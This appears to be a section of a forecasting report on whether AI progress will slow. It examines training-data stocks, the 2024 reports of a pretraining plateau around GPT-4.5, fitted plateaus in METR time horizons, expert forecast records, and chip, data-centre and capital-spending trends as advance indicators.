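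The estimate of the data stock was too low. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to work at least as well, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which accompanied a new version of the study in 2024. This made the estimated stock five times larger. Developers can also repeat text several times with little loss in performance, as the experiments in the section on scaling curves showed, and this increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

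Together, these changes make the stock 10 to 25 times larger. If training sets roughly double each year, the larger stock lasts 3.3 to 4.6 years longer, which matches the move in the central estimate from 2024 to 2028. The 2022 study had listed better filtering of low-quality text among the developments that could prove it wrong, but its 90% interval covered only about two years, too narrow a range to allow for an error of this size.

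The 2024 version estimates an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends strongly on how they balance data against model size. Since $C = 6D^2/r$, a developer that trains on $k$ times as many tokens per parameter uses up a given stock with $1/k$ as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the stock runs out $\ln k/\ln 5$ years sooner. That is one year for $k = 5$ and 2.9 years for $k = 100$, in line with Epoch AI's respective dates of 2027 and 2025. Meta used a $k$ of about 10 for one version of its Llama 3 model.

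Mixture-of-experts models may need even more text. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements in which a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. It estimates that the best training set for such a model would contain 400 trillion tokens at the largest scale possible in 2026. Repeating 40 trillion tokens five times would be worth about 180 trillion fresh tokens, according to the repetition formula given earlier. That formula comes from much smaller datasets, and commenters on the post disagree about whether very large datasets, which already contain many versions of the same facts, can be repeated as often.

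Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could enlarge the stock almost without limit. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it reliably useful only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Reasoning models have since improved most in those areas, partly by training on their own answers after computers had checked them. The 2025 post found no public evidence that this training generalised far beyond those areas, so it is unclear whether synthetic data can replace human text in all subjects.

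Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately. Epoch AI calculates that with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve models by adding parameters, but the total gain could never exceed what 100 times more compute would bring with unlimited data. Epoch AI also expects developers to spend much more on new sources of data as text becomes scarce, and predicts that these efforts will succeed.

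### The record so far

| Series and year of forecast | Sign | Predicted change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2022 | Cost, chip supply, difficulty of managing large runs | End of 3.4-month doubling by about 2024 | Right about the old trend, but growth had already slowed and then stayed near fivefold a year |
| Parameter counts | Chinchilla result, March 2022 | No dated forecast | Growth nearly stopped between 2021 and 2023 |
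| High-quality text, 2022 | Stock less than ten times the largest training set | Growth in training sets falls to about 5% a year around 2024 | Wrong, because the usable stock was much larger |
| All public text, 2024 | Stock of 300 trillion tokens | Full use between 2026 and 2032 | Open |
| Training compute, 2025 | Rising cost of training systems | Growth falls to about 1.4-fold a year after 2027–2029 | Open |

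Only two of these forecasts have a known outcome. If the 2022 compute forecast counts as correct and the 2022 data forecast as wrong, the 95% interval for the success rate of such forecasts runs from about 1% to 99%. Even this interval assumes that the two cases are independent, although they involve many of the same models and developers. The compute forecast would also count as wrong if the test were whether compute growth slowed after January 2022. These forecasts are also among the best known, and nobody has counted how many less prominent warnings of a shortage turned out to be wrong.

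## Predicted plateaus in capability, compared with what happened

Within about a week in November 2024, several news organisations reported that the largest new language models were disappointing the companies that built them. Many readers took this as a sign that AI progress would soon slow. Enough time has passed to compare that warning, a fitted curve and several expert forecasts with what followed.

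### The reports about Orion

The reports concerned pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The Information wrote that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. The article's main example was a new model code-named Orion. According to the passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who tried it said it beat earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that it might be no better at programming.

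Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, extended the story to other companies. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, and three said that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. One said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Hu and Tong (2024) reported in the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase, and the remarks they quoted are consistent with a plateau in pretraining but don't state one. Sutskever called the 2010s "the age of scaling", described a return to an "age of wonder and discovery" in which everyone was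 looking for the next thing, and added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

Insiders mostly blamed a shortage of good training data. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text from its own earlier models, and one employee feared that Orion would end up resembling them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*.

Some commentators drew much broader conclusions. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw growing evidence that exponential growth in AI might be ending and drew a comparison with earlier AI winters. The Decoder supported a similar reading with a chart showing that scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions, had converged since 2023. The chart was weak evidence because scores bunch together near a test's maximum, as the previous section showed.

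Others drew narrower conclusions from the same reports. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* pointed out that pretraining is only one part of AI development. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* accepted that returns to scale might be flattening but saw no slowdown in overall progress.

### How Orion compared with expectations

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that it already lagged behind competitors, and Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) suggested that it might mark the end of an era. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a more precise comparison. These scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

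| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | No | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o (latest version) | November 2024 | No | 129.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 |

Bloomberg's sources said Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, was a smaller step from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. On the ECI, the two steps were about equal: 7.4 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and 7.2 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The interval for GPT-4.5's score runs from 131.4 to 139.3, so its step could have been much smaller. OpenAI also had several more months to refine the model after the leaks.

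The reports' other comparison, with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, set a much higher standard. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* puts it at about ten times GPT-4's. A scaling law predicts equal proportional reductions in error for equal ratios of compute, so even if the trend had held, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should have been only $\ln 10/\ln 67 \approx 55\%$ as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. The rest of the run increased its compute only fourfold, about a third of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale.

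*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, directly tests whether returns to pretraining had fallen. Meta released eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters within eight months. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumed that the models differed mainly in compute and used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as this relationship predicted, or slightly better. The test depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute and extends the relationship well beyond the largest Llama model. Differences in later training could also hide a weakness in pretraining.

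In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" and that GPT-4.5 had performed as predicted from earlier models. He had an obvious interest in saying so, just as Sutskever had in claiming the opposite. Chen's statement and the leaks can both be true, because a model can match its predicted error and still disappoint people who expected more useful abilities or a lower price.

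### A false alarm or a correct warning about one method

The sign was a false warning about AI capability overall. Progress had accelerated earlier in 2024, although nobody had yet measured the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Such a fit can date a break too early, as the previous section explained, but every published date for the break is before the November reports.

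The sign was more accurate as a warning about pretraining. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 scored about 12 points higher. GPT-4.5 used far more pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only 7 points higher. According to tmychow, it also did worse than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost one-fiftieth as much to use. Pretraining could therefore follow its scaling law and still be a poor use of additional money. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

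Two weeks before GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the company's "last non-chain-of-thought model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI then concentrated on post-training.

It is less clear that Orion's results prompted this change. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the same month it finished Orion's first round of training. Chen said researchers had been developing the reasoning approach for one and a half to two years. Disappointment with Orion can't have started that work, though it may have led OpenAI to give the work more resources.

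An observer in November 2024 could have known most of this, because the Reuters and Bloomberg reports both described o1 and similar work at other companies. The reports showed that pretraining was becoming less attractive while a successor was already producing results. The forecasting mistake was to treat pretraining and overall capability as the same trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5's poor reception seemed to confirm the earlier headlines, so the mistake continued after the launch.

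### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues published a more precise challenge to the trend in February 2026. They took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon in minutes, $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants. The ceiling is $\gamma$, and the inflection point is at half that height, where $\delta_1 d + \delta_2 = 0$. Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

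Measurements on either side of that date give a rough estimate of the ceiling. On METR's tasks at the time, o3 had a horizon of about 90 minutes in April 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later gave GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. It reported that its new method had raised the estimate by 55%, so the old value was about 138 minutes. A straight line between the two models gives about 112 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 225 minutes.

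Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit. METR estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours on the old tasks, which was above the ceiling, though the interval ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. The next measurements were more clearly above it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more that spring.

METR had changed its method in between, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the fit. The change raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Even raised by 55%, the fit's ceiling would be just under six hours, about half the value for Opus 4.6.

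### Why minutes and log-minutes give different answers

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes. A 10% error for GPT-5, at 138 minutes, adds about 190 to the total squared error, while a 10% error for GPT-4, at about five minutes, adds 0.25. About half a dozen models from the last year of data therefore determine almost the whole shape of the curve, and the preceding years of exponential growth have little effect on it.

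METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error has the same weight for every model. This suits the data better than fitting the horizon itself if typical errors grow in proportion to the horizon, as METR's wide intervals for the best models suggest. The choice depends on how the errors behave because neither scale is a natural measure of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues this about capability scales in general.

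The choice also affects how well each curve appears to fit. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since it scores errors in minutes while METR's curve minimises errors in log-minutes. They also report that METR had tried a logistic curve itself and found an inflection point far in the future. Switching between reasonable fitting methods can therefore shift the estimated turning point by years, as one would expect from the mathematics of early logistic growth.

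### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

The second fit uses the product of base model and reasoning ability described earlier. For a reasoning model,

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big]$$

where $b$ is the ability of the base model, $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, and both follow logistic curves. For other models the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues estimated this version from each model's successes and failures on individual tasks, so the longest horizons don't dominate as they do in the first fit. The inflection points fell on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

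The data offer little support for either date. The last clearly non-reasoning model in the sample is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. After that, nearly every measurement shows only the product of $b$ and $r$, so faster growth in $b$ with slower growth in $r$ could produce the same numbers. The reasoning date is more than six months after the last observation and comes mostly from the assumption that reasoning follows a logistic curve.

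Some evidence also points against a plateau in base models. Researchers can test a model without letting it write out intermediate steps, which removes much of the benefit of reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 at roughly 15 to 40 minutes under this restriction. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median forecast that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Growth in these horizons had clearly not stopped, although GPT-6 Astra is close to the limit of what the tasks can measure, and some of the gain may come from later training instead of pretraining.

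Ge and colleagues found that their two-part model and METR's original trend give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. By then, both forecasts were too low. Under METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes would have grown to about seven hours by July 2026, or ten after the most generous adjustment for the new method. Opus 4.6 had already passed ten hours in February.

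The flattening is still hard to test, because by July 2026 the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier tasks. Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line up to September 2026, which is weak evidence against a plateau, but two months is too short a period to rule one out.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not present their dates as firm predictions. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. They listed as limitations the small sample, evaluation on the data used for fitting, and the larger number of parameters. Their broader argument, that growth would end without further breakthroughs, is independent of the dates but doesn't predict when the breakthroughs will stop.

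### Expert panels

Forecasting panels combine many people's judgement instead of relying on one curve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about AI results up to 2025. It later reported the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened:

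| Result by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The specialists' probabilities implied that about one of these four results would happen, and the superforecasters' implied fewer than one. All four happened. The questions are related, so a single mistaken belief about the pace of progress could explain every miss, and four questions about tests are weak evidence about forecasts for the wider economy. But all the errors were underestimates of progress.

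Later revisions did not follow measured capability closely either. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025, then partway back by mid-2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. One of the group's forecasters assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, slower than METR's recent trend. In April 2026, the group moved its dates earlier, partly because horizons had grown faster than it had assumed.

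For much of 2025, therefore, forecasters expected advanced AI later than they had before, while the ECI kept rising at its faster rate. Anyone who used their revisions as an early sign would have expected a slowdown that didn't appear. The revisions were a poor guide to the slope of the trend over the following year, but they weren't necessarily mistakes, since a forecaster can postpone a date for other reasons, such as a belief that the remaining problems are harder.

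### The case for slowing in 2027

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a more specific reason to expect slower progress. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and learns from whether it succeeded. Ord estimates that this is about a million times less efficient than pretraining, because the model may write many thousands of tokens before it receives one result, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token.

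Developers could ignore the inefficiency while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of their compute. Suppose pretraining uses an amount of compute $P$ and reinforcement learning uses $R$. If $R$ grows a millionfold, from $P/1{,}000{,}000$ to $P$, the total $P+R$ only doubles. Ord thinks an increase of about this size had taken place by October 2025. Another tenfold increase in $R$ raises the total from $2P$ to $11P$, a factor of 5.5. If compute budgets grow fivefold a year, that tenfold increase takes about a year, whereas the previous six together only doubled the total.

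Ord also argues that much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer, which users pay for each time they use a model. One counterargument is that longer reasoning can't bring an older model up to a newer one's level. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of around ten minutes however much text it writes, while GPT-5 exceeds two hours. The price of a given level of ability has also tended to fall quickly after a model first reaches it.

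Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* used this reasoning to predict that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. It called this a best guess and said that progress could speed up instead. The predicted slowdown in 2026 has little support so far. The ECI showed none up to September 2026, and METR's assessment at Anthropic, discussed in the previous section, found an acceleration.

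Ord expects the slowing to become noticeable from 2027, so his forecast is still unresolved. His argument identifies a measurable cause, as the leakage argument did for processor speeds, but like the warning about Orion, it applies to only one method. tmychow predicted in 2025 that the rising costs of reinforcement learning and long reasoning would eventually lead developers to return to larger pretraining runs. If they return early enough, total capability could keep improving at the same pace even if Ord is right about reinforcement learning.

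A slowdown would also take time to confirm. If growth in the ECI fell in January 2027 from 14 points a year to its earlier rate of 8, the change would take nine or ten months to reach two standard errors, given the scatter and frequency of new records assumed in the previous section.

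## Chip supply, construction times and spending as advance indicators

A slowdown could take most of a year to show up in capability scores. But training compute depends on chips, buildings and loans that companies arrange long before a model exists, so a shortage of any of these could be an early sign. CSET's 2022 forecast already used cost and chip supply, but much better data on both are now available.

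### Four factors behind training compute

The compute used in a training run is a product of four factors:

$$C = n \times p \times T \times u$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's peak operations per second, $T$ is the length of the run, and $u$ is the share of that peak capacity the run uses. When one factor stops growing, total growth on a logarithmic scale falls by the amount that factor had been contributing.

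Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown among the largest models since 2018. The last column shows how fast compute would grow if that factor stayed constant and the others kept growing as before.

| Factor | Growth per year | Total growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.41-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Training duration | 1.53-fold | 2.6-fold |
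| Share of capacity used | 1.1-fold | 3.6-fold |

Together the four rates give 4.0-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for this set of models. The figure for capacity used is the least certain because it comes from only 22 models.

Developers can make up for a limit on one factor by increasing another. If training duration stopped growing, they could keep total growth unchanged by increasing the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Supercomputer builders did the same for several years after progress in individual processors stalled.

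### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Among frontier language models since 2020, training duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Longer runs have a cost that grows with their length. A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate $g$, a run of length $T$ is worth

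$$T e^{-gT}$$

in effective compute, relative to other runs that end on the same date. This is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.40$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach it in May 2027.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be only 5.7 months, and typical frontier runs would have passed it early in 2026. The benefit of longer training also fades gradually. Six-month and twelve-month runs are both worth only about 6% less than a run of the best length, so most of the benefit is gone before runs reach the limit.

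If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, training compute will grow $5/1.4 \approx 3.6$-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time will lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Epoch AI notes that developers could respond by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters.

### The share of the world's chips

If the world's total stock of AI chips grows about as fast as quarterly sales, at 2.5-fold a year, the fivefold trend in training compute breaks down roughly as

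$$5 \approx 2.5 \times 1.4 \times 1.4$$

The first factor of 1.4 comes from longer training runs. The second is the remaining growth, most of which must come from frontier runs using a larger share of the world's chips. Once runs can't get any longer and their share of chips can't rise any further, growth in training compute falls to the 2.5-fold rate of chip supply.

Developers' share of the world's AI compute cannot exceed 100%, so the timing of a slowdown is easier to calculate from that share than from a curve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would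 reach 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8.

After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

An individual developer can also move compute from experiments to its final training run, so the compute used for that run could keep growing for a while after growth in the developer's total compute slowed.

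### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in developers' compute would slow before money ran out. They reasoned that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will instead fund perhaps a tenfold step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each larger step also takes longer to build:

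| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

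Edelman and Ho's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although elsewhere in the same article they say eight months. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, they expected it around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

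A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold steps above $15 billion, so the final lead time would be less than two years longer. The total delay is five years because each step starts only after the previous one has produced results, so the waits add up.

Edelman and Ho raised several objections to their own estimate. Investors might learn to judge returns before deployment, for example from benchmarks that better reflect economic value. Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Edelman and Ho still expected a slowdown, but thought it might be half as large as they had estimated.

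Investment has so far grown faster than the assumed 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025. Growth at the assumed rate would have brought this to $35 billion in 2026, but its president testified that it would spend $50 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

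Lenders also funded each step before seeing the returns on the previous one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before revenue surged. Google and Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Edelman and Ho do not account for suppliers willing to share the risk in this way.

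Construction has been quick as well. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 went from no working chips in September 2025 to the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a standard unit, by November 2026. Edelman and Ho cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site. But Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though Meta may keep expanding it after that.

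None of this settles a forecast for 2030 or 2035. The most severe item in the table, the construction of new chip factories, applies when spending reaches about $300 billion, several times what any AI developer now spends on compute in a year.

### From compute growth to capability

A slowdown in compute would matter most if it also slowed capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how much it would. They start by assuming that the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of algorithms $A$:

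$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by $A$ shows that its growth rate, $g_A$, is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. If $E$ grows at a steady rate $g_E$, that expression settles at a constant value only when $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, so algorithms end up improving at the rate $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$.

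Suppose that a 1% increase in $AC$ lengthens the time horizon by $\varepsilon$%. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate $g$, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A) = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. The multiplier is about 0.9 with the values that Whitfill and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, $\varepsilon \approx 0.45$ and $\lambda/\beta \approx 0.95$.

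If time horizons double every four months and compute growth halves, time horizons will double every eight months. Halving means half the slope on a logarithmic chart, so fivefold annual growth in compute becomes $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$-fold. Over two years, time horizons would grow eightfold instead of 64-fold.

In this model only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI gets better at improving its own algorithms and progress sustains itself without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that only compute matters is contestable, and they sketch a version that includes human researchers. In that version, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

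The main evidence that $\varepsilon$ is constant comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mostly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers used compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

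A bigger problem is that the derivation relies on time horizons having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, while most later analyses found faster growth from 2024, when the trend in training compute had not changed. METR also attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research work, which the model rules out. Proportionality could still hold for the 2024 acceleration if compute for experiments also began growing faster then, but outsiders have little data on that.

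### How long a compute slowdown would delay milestones

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They project that compute growth will slow around 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% time horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. If the flattening among the largest models is real, a 50% time horizon of one week would arrive seven years behind the trend instead of two.

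Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If growth drops from $g_1$ to $g_2$, and the old trend would have reached a milestone $s$ years after the slowdown began, the delay is

$$s\left(\frac{g_1}{g_2}-1\right)$$

When growth halves, the delay equals $s$. Each year that the slowdown is postponed therefore removes a year of delay.

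OpenAI's plans have since grown. By May 2026 it forecast data-centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Neither this forecast nor the $50 billion of spending in 2026 covers 2028 to 2030, when the slowdown is projected to happen. If OpenAI has brought forward spending without raising its plans for those years, the slowdown would be sharper than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

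The lag between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in capability is also uncertain. In the model, if $\lambda = 1$ and compute growth drops from fivefold to 2.2-fold, algorithmic progress falls halfway to its new, lower rate in about six months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a longer lag, because developers need time to learn to use larger clusters and can get more from the ones they already have. If compute slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect AI progress to be obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. A lag that long would make compute a useful early sign for capability, but the estimate is one person's judgement.

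### Chips and memory

Chip sales are the most direct measure of supply. In its analysis of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Other suppliers can also offset a lull at Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. These numbers are uncertain because most companies don't disclose exact sales, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

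Buyers need from a few weeks to about six months to install new chips, and a frontier training run takes several months more. A drop in chip sales could therefore give roughly six months to a year of warning before it affected new models.

Component supply could be an earlier indicator. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main limits on chip output in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than production of the processors themselves. By May 2026, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. That rise could reflect scarcity or an increase in the amount of memory on each chip.

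Edelman and Ho estimate that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to receive the equipment. If memory factories are similar, a fall in their equipment orders could give about two years' warning. Nobody appears to have tested whether these orders predict AI compute.

### Data centres and power

Large construction sites are difficult to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and permits. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for power capacity at a single site had been doubling every ten months. The record for computing capacity had been doubling faster, every seven months, because chips were doing more work per unit of electricity.

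In June 2026, Epoch AI used these data to project that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the size of the largest site would return to its trend around the end of that year. Epoch AI's fitted trend line puts the largest site at about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. If Colossus 2 were still the largest then, with 1.5 million, it would be more than 60% below the trend.

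Someone who saw only the records might conclude that growth had broken down, but someone who also knew about the sites under construction would expect a temporary dip. The recovery would be partial, since the 3.7 million projected for Hyperion in January 2028 is still about 30% below the trend line.

Construction data can give about two years of warning. They are more reliable for setting an upper limit on available compute than for forecasting it, because a gigawatt site will rarely be running within a year if construction hasn't begun, but a site already under construction can fall behind schedule. The data cover individual sites, so a developer that trained one model across several sites could use more compute than the largest of them contains.

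A shortage of new power plants or grid connections might show up even earlier, several years before it affects scaling. According to Edelman and Ho, large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. An AI company can avoid part of that wait by working with companies that already have grid connections, which is why Anthropic's programme uses five sites from different developers.

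### Capital spending and revenue

Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, plan their capital spending a year or more ahead and report it every quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Some of this pays for leases and power contracts that won't provide capacity until later, so cuts to those could give one or two years' warning of a slowdown.

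Even if spending stopped growing, growth in the world's stock of AI compute would slow only gradually. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If spending then stayed flat while performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the stock would still double in the first year and grow by about three-quarters in the second, with growth then slowing towards 49% a year.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that, starting in the third quarter, five of these companies would together spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Further growth would then depend more on savings and borrowing. Interest rates could show whether lenders are becoming cautious. In Anthropic's chip financing, investors charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on a smaller part that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Much higher rates on similar unguaranteed debt in later deals could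 be an early sign of less construction a year or two ahead.

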